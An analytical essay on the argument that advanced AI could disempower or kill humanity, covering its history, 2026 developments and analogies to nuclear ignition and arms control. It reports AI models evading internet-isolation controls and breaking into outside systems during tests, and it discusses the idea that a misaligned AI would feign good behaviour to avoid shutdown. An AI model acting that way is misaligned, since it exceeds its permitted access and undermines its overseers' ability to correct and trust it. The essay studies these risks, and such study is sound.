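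Butler thought the machines would keep us as we keep horses and dogs, and treat us kindly rather than kill us, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build more of them. He admitted that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which he found hard to imagine. He ended his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and added that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun. The letter is partly a joke, but later writers kept returning to his worry that people would lose control without ever deciding to hand it over, because they would welcome each improvement by itself.

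In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He expected them eventually to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 remark by Turing, that even if we kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", our species would feel greatly humbled.

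The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, Good (1965) held in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building one early.

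The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome. He also argued that people could not keep such a machine locked up, comparing it to a person confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years while about five minutes passed for the jailers, and would sooner or later offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. He thought laws against building the machine would also fail, because they would only ensure that someone else built it first. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none appeared. Vinge predicted one between 2005 and 2030.

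These writers had little to say about why a machine would harm anyone. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave an answer that doesn't depend on malice. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder. He also argued that machines with very different goals would benefit from similar means. Whether its goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, a machine will do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires resources. People might be in its way, or it might have a use for the materials they are made of. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work on the subject.

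Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, applied this reasoning to the way companies now build AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they stress that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its goals, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system has ended up pursuing. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food but didn't stop them from inventing sweeteners with no energy in them. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence might well destroy us, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban.

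By then leaders of the industry had endorsed a milder version of the warning. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that some of the people pursuing the technology hardest had signed. The statement gave neither a probability nor a mechanism, so people could agree to it for different reasons.

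The argument behind it has five premises:

1. Machines can surpass us at every task that matters for gaining and keeping power.
2. This may happen soon.
3. Their goals will not reliably be ours.
4. Such machines could disempower or kill us, and would.
5. Competition will keep anyone from stopping in time.

### Can machines surpass us, and how soon?

Mathematics provides some of the best evidence for the first two premises. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million-dollar prize. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. On 6 October the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts. Klainerman notes that these included work on the Riemann hypothesis and two other prize problems. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's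 four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model has since disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

Klainerman, a mathematician, wrote in October, before the Poincaré result. He doubts that AI can invent new concepts, though he doesn't deny that it can prove hard theorems. He illustrates the difference with Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Today's AI systems pursue objectives that people give them, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

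The Poincaré result makes it harder to set any limit on what AI can prove, but it doesn't refute him. People had posed the problem decades earlier. It may take years to see whether the solution contains ideas as fertile as Galois's, as it did with Galois, whose main work appeared fourteen years after his death.

The danger, however, depends on a narrower set of abilities. A machine that never founded a branch of mathematics might still be better than any person at breaking into computers, making plans or designing a virus. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They had no human help, but they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. No model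 had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April of that year.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what it changes in the world. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They also expect it to gain little advantage over trained people in forecasting and persuasion, where chance and human stubbornness limit what anyone can achieve. They think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

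This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years. It is less reassuring about a single dangerous system, which might do harm long before most firms learned to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. No industry had to reorganise around the models before they could do this.

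### Can machines improve themselves?

An intelligence explosion would make the second premise much more urgent, because little time might pass between the first machines that match us and machines far beyond us. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), saw no reason to find such a rapid gain plausible.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) explains how the intelligence explosion could stall. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that they would improve themselves at a runaway pace. Being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, and each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose a machine starts at level 1, its first redesign adds 0.5, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain cannot exceed 0.5/(1 − *r*), however many redesigns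 there are.

| Size of each gain relative to the last (*r*) | Highest level the machine can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 51 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The first row is Walsh's example. The others show that diminishing returns guarantee a ceiling, but that the ceiling can be high. Nobody knows the value of *r*, or even whether it stays the same from one redesign to the next. Walsh also points out that all of this depends on how we measure intelligence, since growth that looks explosive on one scale is a straight line on another.

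Klainerman doubts that AI systems can improve themselves without human direction. He accepts that they already improve parts of the process used to build them. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying model. But people choose the goals and direct the work. He compares this with attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components separately, but nobody has made them sustain one another.

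The argument doesn't require AI systems to be as self-sufficient as a cell. A cell has to keep going without chemists, but an AI company has thousands of staff who can do what its systems can't. Progress could become very fast with people still involved, though Klainerman is right that the slowest human step would then limit the pace.

Google DeepMind's recent statements differ on how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published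 on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Something may have changed in those weeks, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old rate of progress. For now, the October report is better evidence on speed because it rests on measurements, which showed no explosion.

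### Would a machine's goals be ours?

In July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the company at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on misalignment, explaining that the faulty setups had made the break-ins possible but the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead.

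Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. If the immediate problem is that agents access systems they shouldn't, it may be easier to improve security than to improve the agents' goals. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, replied in effect that existing defences were built for human attackers, who have to sleep. She said that with 10,000 agents working together, "you will figure out a way".

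Dinaburg is right about these cases, since a disconnected test network would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. But the third premise is about what a system does when a barrier fails, and here the models did things their makers did not want. Still, recklessness in pursuing an assigned task is very different from a lasting wish to be rid of us. The incidents support the claim that AI systems do not *reliably* share our goals much better than they support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would certainly want something fatal.

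One might reply that AI systems behave well in most of their work, and that engineers can correct the rest as they find it. Bostrom answers that a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because misbehaviour would get it shut down or retrained. If he is right, safe and dangerous systems would both behave well, so neither side can settle the debate by watching today's systems do their jobs. Researchers would need evidence from inside the systems, or from tests that a system can't recognise as tests.

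### Could it kill everyone?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument assumes too readily that intelligence brings power. A clever system can control a power grid or a bank only if somebody connects it to one, and they expect organisations to demand reliable performance on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. They would put many of the defences outside the system, through audits, limited permissions and monitoring, so that safety doesn't depend on the system having the right goals.

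Defenders of the argument can answer that a machine that behaved well only during testing would pass such a trial. It might also take access without waiting for permission, as OpenAI's models did in July. Even so, people would have to notice machines accumulating power and fail to reverse it, and the harder a takeover is to hide, the more chances people have to respond.

Extinction requires more than a takeover. Butler's machines spared us because they needed us, and today's AI depends on people to run power stations, mine metals and make computer chips. A machine that killed everyone now would soon stop running. It would first have to build robots that could do all this work, or else be indifferent to its own survival, and Bostrom says most goals give a machine a reason to protect its survival. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for disempowerment than for death. That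 gap would close as automation spread, and people who had lost control could not insist on being kept alive. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility.

### Would anyone stop in time?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon said on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster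 if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but said it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence's goals match ours and was not clearly on course to find one.

This was a personal estimate that he did not derive from five premises. Someone who did could reach his figure by giving each premise a probability of about 63%, assuming the earlier ones were true, since 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.1. At 80% each the result is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%, so people who differ only moderately on each premise can end up very far apart. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

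Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticised Coxon for offering no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposal for what to do. The criticism is fair if Coxon's post was meant to prove misconduct. The post is better supported as testimony about what researchers believe, because several current employees confirmed it. Their agreement still shows only that the belief is sincere, and critics who regard such warnings as a sales pitch deny even that.

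Members of Congress reacted within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens, mostly Democrats, who wanted urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A senior Democrat who asked not to be named said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that wider talks between the parties ran into disagreement over how far to go. On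 16 September, advocacy organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

President Trump at first said he had no concerns about the matter, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* (2026). On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that he thought limits on AI would please only China. This was Vinge's argument about competition, which Trump used as a reason to go faster.

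By then the heads of the companies were asking for slower development instead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for it in an essay published on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

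The main objection to the fifth premise is that if everyone in a race would rather slow down, they ought to be able to reach an agreement they can check. Governments did so with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, though fallout made violations hard to hide and the arms race went on. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that governments could monitor AI similarly, by tracking the advanced chips it needs. They must therefore believe that the fifth premise can be made false, even though they are the most pessimistic about the others.

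Trump did change course. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 3 December Reuters reported that six of them had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Auditors might make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the accord has not yet led to a slowdown. In November, two months after their leaders had asked for a slower pace, Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable models.

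## Older forms of argument that recur in the AI debate

People first applied most of the reasoning in the AI argument to other dangers. In 1942, physicists worried about a process that might run away once it started, and in 1946, governments argued over how to stop an arms race that no country would quit on its own. An argument can resemble one that failed and still have true premises. But we know how the older cases turned out, so we can see which step went wrong and check the same step now.

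### Trends carried to their limit

One older form of argument extends a trend well beyond the range anyone has observed. Buffon timed cooling iron balls and extended the result to the Earth, and Kelvin divided the Sun's store of heat by its rate of heat loss. Coxon reasoned similarly in his resignation post, quoted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and pointed out that everyone had seen the progress so far and that it was not slowing.

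Kelvin could base his forecast on a physical law, an advantage that AI forecasters lack. Energy can't be created, so a Sun with a fixed store of it must eventually go out, and the main uncertainty was the size of the store. A graph of AI capability shows that test scores rose while companies spent more on computing and research, and the scores could level off if the money ran short or the methods stopped working. Tests of coding or mathematics are also only a rough guide to how much harm a system could do, whereas Buffon wanted to know how long hot bodies take to cool and could time them directly.

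Buffon and Kelvin correctly predicted that the heat would run out but misjudged when. Both had simplified the problem to make it solvable. Ben Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that people who forecast AI do this too. In one of his examples, a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra assumed what she acknowledged was a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse.

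Landau-Taylor concludes that such calculations have no value for predicting the future. Kelvin's example suggests this is too harsh. His date for the Sun was wrong, but his calculation correctly implied that either the Sun was young or it had some unknown source of energy. An AI forecast can likewise show which assumption its date depends on, even if nobody should rely on the date. Kelvin's omission made the end seem too near, but omissions in AI forecasts could make the date either too early or too late. A shortage of chips would delay progress, and AI that did its own research would speed it up.

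### Processes that run away

In July 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the second possibility to a bomb. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes him as saying that AI's ability to create better AI could reach a critical point "like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison is fairly close, because in each of the cases below, the process keeps growing if one ratio is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

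| Process | Ratio that must exceed 1 | What people knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission in a bomb | New fissions caused by each fission | Measured before anyone built a bomb |
| Fire in the atmosphere | Energy gained from fusion, divided by energy lost | At most about 0.6, on pessimistic assumptions |
| Intelligence explosion | Size of each improvement, divided by the one before | Unknown |

The figure of 0.6 is the rounded reciprocal of 1.6, the physicists' lowest safety factor. The Manhattan Project produced two arguments about runaway reactions, and the one about the bomb was right even though the one about igniting the atmosphere was wrong. Someone who dismissed all such arguments as scare stories would have been wrong about the bomb.

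The physicists could answer the question about the air because they had equations for both the gain and the loss, and a pessimistic value for the one quantity they hadn't measured. An equivalent calculation for AI would compare how much each better system helps with research against how much harder the next improvement is to find. These are reasonable counterparts to gain and loss, but nobody has reliable equations for either. The physicists' pessimism also doesn't transfer well to AI. It worked because even their worst case was safe, whereas the worst plausible ratio of gain to loss for AI is above 1, so assuming the worst predicts an intelligence explosion.

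Past progress is a limited guide to whether the ratio is above 1, because ratios slightly above and slightly below 1 give similar results at first. In Walsh's model, a machine with a ratio of 0.9 reaches level 2.4 after three redesigns, and one with a ratio of 1.1 reaches 2.7. After fifty redesigns, the levels are 6 and 583. Google DeepMind's report of steady progress in October 2026 is therefore good evidence that no explosion had happened, but weaker evidence about whether one is coming. The ratio may also change as AI takes over more of the work.

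Once past the threshold, a fire that spread through the whole atmosphere would kill everyone, whereas machines that improved themselves very quickly would be deadly only if they also had harmful goals and the means to act on them. But a ratio below 1 guarantees safety only in the case of the atmosphere, because AI could level off and still end up far more capable than people.

Scientists also had to reconsider the ignition question as the technology changed. Wiescher and Langanke describe how the estimated safety margin shrank as bombs grew. Underwater tests added denser surroundings and more hydrogen, and hydrogen bombs increased the sudden release of energy by up to a thousand times. Worry continued throughout the testing programme. In 1961 a 50-megaton Soviet bomb did not ignite the air, which was reassuring but gave only limited information about much larger bombs. Similarly, a company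 that finds one AI model safe learns only a limited amount about a much stronger one.

The original analysis was a careful study of what bombs might do to nitrogen, but it also missed a reaction that affected the whole planet. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its share of the carbon in the air. The analysis's conclusion still stood, because this reaction could not have set the atmosphere on fire.

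### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to do their own version of the ignition calculation by working out the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

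The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper Tegmark wrote with three students. The paper acknowledges that the story behind the name is apocryphal. It gives Compton's figure as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million. The Guardian gives one in three million, which is ninety times smaller, and Pearl Buck's article gives three in a million. The physicists calculated no such probability.

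Tegmark told the Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. But the method in the paper by Engels and colleagues is still far from supporting that figure. They had tried it only on relatively simple games, and they considered more realistic tests the most important next step. The paper also cites widely differing expert views on the chance of losing control of AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it close to zero, Dario Amodei puts it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reportedly considers losing control the default outcome.

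Hinton's own public estimate is lower. He has put the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune. The two estimates may be compatible if the higher one assumes that somebody has already built a superintelligence. A company that asked its experts for the Compton constant would first need to tell them whether to assume this, or they would be answering different questions.

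Engels and colleagues make a more useful point about repetition. They consider a scheme in which trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones, which go on to supervise systems stronger still. Suppose each round has the same chance *p* of a failure that loses control for good, and a new round begins every τ years. The chance of still being in control after *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

This is Laplace's sum for comets again. The time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*). If a new round begins every six months, an interval chosen only for illustration, the results are:

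| Chance of failure in each round | Time until control is as likely lost as kept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 34 years |
| 0.1% | 346 years |
| Three in a million | 116,000 years |

A 1% risk might seem acceptable for a single model but be far too high for a policy of replacing models twice a year. Starting new rounds half as often doubles every length of time in the table, so companies could reduce the danger by slowing down even if they could not make any single round safer.

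Tegmark is right to ask companies for more than confidence. A closer counterpart to the ignition calculation would be for a company to list what a system would need to do to escape and show how far short it falls, using pessimistic assumptions throughout. This may be possible for weak systems that plainly lack a necessary skill. For stronger ones, the company would have to rely on the system's goals, and there is no agreed way to measure those, so AI does not yet have an equivalent of the physicists' safety factor. TheZvi reports that a Google DeepMind researcher, who signed a statement as Xerxes, observed that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will go on doing so when it matters.

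### Replacement by another kind of being

Cuvier's fossils showed that whole kinds of animal had vanished, and he imagined that new creatures might one day replace those alive now. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that a visit to a zoo shows who wins when species compete. Humans are not in the cages, he said, because "it tends to be the smarter species that dominates". In July 2026, Nate Soares similarly described a future in which a "new mechanical species" had outcompeted us.

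The fossil record supports part of this argument, since species do disappear and nothing exempts ours. But it doesn't support the rule that the smarter species wins. An asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and most extinct animals did not lose to a cleverer rival. Tegmark's rule rests mainly on the success of one species, our own. The animals in the zoo also had no part in designing us, while people decide how to build and train AI, even if they control the result imperfectly.

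Hinton's comparison allows for this. He likens humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the cub is safe. Its weakness is that everyone knows what tiger cubs become, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so there is less reason to be sure of either disaster or safety.

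The fear of replacement has done great harm before. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Tyler Harper explains that Darwin made extinction seem ordinary, a result of small changes over long periods, and therefore something people might plan against. Early science fiction inspired by Darwin featured rival species, but many British intellectuals came to believe the danger lay within humanity, because poorer people were having more children than the rich. Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement in 1883 to control who had children. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world", and in 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared the poor to cancer cells.

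The biological collapse that eugenicists predicted did not come, but governments used eugenics to justify sterilising and killing people. The eugenicists' mistake was to treat other human beings as a threat to humanity. Restricting a machine that nobody has built is very different, at least if the machine would have no interests of its own. But Harper's history is a good reason to ask who would be harmed by any plan to save the species, and whether the supposed rival is displacing anyone.

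### Rivals who cannot stop alone

In 1932 Clement Attlee, later Britain's prime minister, told Parliament that air warfare would wipe out civilisation unless countries restrained it. He saw no defence against bombers, and thought no country could restrain its air force while civil aviation remained in national hands, so he favoured putting civil aviation under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed similar international control for atomic energy.

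The American plan began with consultants led by Oppenheimer, whose work became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They judged that ordinary inspections would not be enough. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the alternative, in which an international Atomic Development Authority would take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onward. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working.

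President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Before presenting it, Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that failure would make everyone "the slave of fear", as Williams (2005) recounts. The Soviet Union answered within days with its own plan, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before accepting controls, so each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk.

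Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since at least early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American government had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

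AI companies now describe themselves as caught in the same trap. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Future of Life Institute had gone further in October 2025, when it launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures.

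Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The atomic bomb fitted this well, since a country that had it alone gained an enormous advantage. AI fits only if the winner survives to benefit. Tegmark thinks whoever builds superintelligence first will lose along with everyone else. If all the rivals believed him, none would have a reason to race, and reassurance about one another would matter more than punishment. They carry on partly because some of them don't believe him, or think their own version would be the safe one.

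A treaty would face some of the old obstacles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty and admits that it would cost the United States its technological lead and might expose secrets to inspectors. It argues that racing would be worse. Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI is harder to control than the bomb:

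- Private companies do most of the work, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes.
- Nuclear tests are easier to detect than the development of an AI system.
- A country that can strike back after any attack gains little from more bombs, but there may be no point at which more capable AI stops being useful.
- The whole world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, and AI may give no comparable demonstration before governments need to act.

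They also see one advantage today, because the great powers have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Baruch's failure shows that governments may seriously consider a radical plan and still not carry it out. Later events also count against his claim that there were only two choices. The arms race he feared did happen, but humanity survived it without a world authority, and rivals later reached narrower agreements. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the American-Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons as evidence that even bitter enemies can cooperate. Signore Galilei similarly argues that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. But limited agreements worked for nuclear weapons because having a bomb did not by itself destroy anyone. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, a treaty that most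 countries obeyed might not be enough.

### Warnings from the builders

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill about a nuclear arms race in May 1944 and President Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first nuclear test. Scientists on the Manhattan Project also warned the government in 1945. People now building AI warn about their own work too. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that without better methods we would permanently lose control of a superintelligence. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

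Bohr was right about the arms race, but the scientists had much less success with their remedy, because knowing how a bomb worked did little to help them predict what Stalin would accept. A builder's warning is stronger evidence about the technology than about politics. Estimates like Hinton's involve both, since they depend on what AI will be able to do and whether people will stop in time. AI's builders also understand their subject less well than the atomic scientists did. By 1945 physicists could explain in detail why a bomb should explode, while the warnings about superintelligence concern a machine that nobody has seen at work or yet knows how to make safe.

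Another difference is that the atomic scientists had no shares to sell. Critics accused Hubinger of marketing through fear when he supported Coxon, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The accusation fits Coxon poorly because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have needed six to keep any of his shares. Giving them up shows that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his prediction more accurate.

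According to TechSpot, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic stay in the race because they believe "no one else will act responsibly". Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the German programme never got far. The scientists could not easily have known this at the start, but their example suggests that anyone who justifies a race by pointing to a rival should keep checking how close the rival is.

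### Old reassurances in new forms

Jefferson trusted that nature would not let a species die out. The nearest present equivalent is the belief that some natural limit will stop machines before they become dangerous, such as Walsh's suggestion that each improvement will be smaller than the last. Natural limits do sometimes prevent disasters. Bethe correctly said that atmospheric ignition was impossible, and he could explain where the energy would go. Walsh's argument is better than Jefferson's because it also offers a mechanism, which Jefferson's lacked, but Walsh can't show that the mechanism would take effect in time.

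Other people accepted that humanity might disappear and expected something equally good to follow. Many Victorians thought improved descendants would replace us. Some futurists now say much the same about machines, which they count as part of humanity. In a passage that Harper quotes from *X-Risk*, Moynihan suggests that growing up as a species may mean leaving "our evolutionary past behind". But a species can also die out without heirs, as the mammoth did. A successor also might not care about anything we value, and a machine that turned the planet into paperclips would be our successor only in that it came after us. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hopes instead that people will live alongside many superintelligences, which is more comforting because nobody has to be replaced.

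A third reassurance is that experts would have noticed any real danger, but their silence is reassuring only if somebody has had good reason to investigate. Physicists did notice that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, as Nautilus describes. Geologists did much worse with asteroids, because their rule against explanations involving worldwide catastrophes discouraged them from looking for evidence of one.

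Many AI experts have warned of the danger. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* maintains that companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten us, and acknowledges that the industry disagrees. Brookings may be right, since people who build a technology can overestimate it. But this claim can't rest on an absence of warnings, so it needs evidence about what the systems can do. The break-ins of July 2026 count against it, though they fall well short of a threat to humanity. Brookings also accepts that companies will eventually have to deal with the danger if they continue towards superintelligence.

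## Predictions of catastrophe that failed, and why

Since the First World War, people have repeatedly predicted that technology would soon destroy civilisation, and it hasn't. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium treats the forecasts of air war, famine, pollution and nuclear winter as one recurring pattern. But forecasts can fail for different reasons. The mechanism may not exist, or may be much weaker than the forecaster thought. People may adapt, or the warning may lead them to prevent the disaster. They may be lucky, or the disaster may still be coming, but later than the forecaster said. Many of these predictions are also quoted as a single sentence, copied from one list to the next without its original conditions.

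### The bomber

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". According to the history blog Airminded, he was then Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with few duties. People often say he was prime minister at the time, but his first two terms had ended and his third had not begun.

He gave two reasons in a passage that CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020) reproduces. Aircraft could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war, and defenders had too much sky to search. There are about 300 cubic miles of air below 20,000 feet over a city ten miles across, and in 1932 pilots had to search it by eye.

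At the end of *The bomber will always get through* (Baldwin, 1932), Baldwin said that when the next war came and "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", chiefly by air power, the young should not blame the old. Some newspapers reported that he had said Europe itself would be wiped out, which is a stronger claim. Baldwin also thought air warfare would end if young men's consciences turned against it. He expected little from treaties, and said near the start of the speech that disarmament would not stop war.

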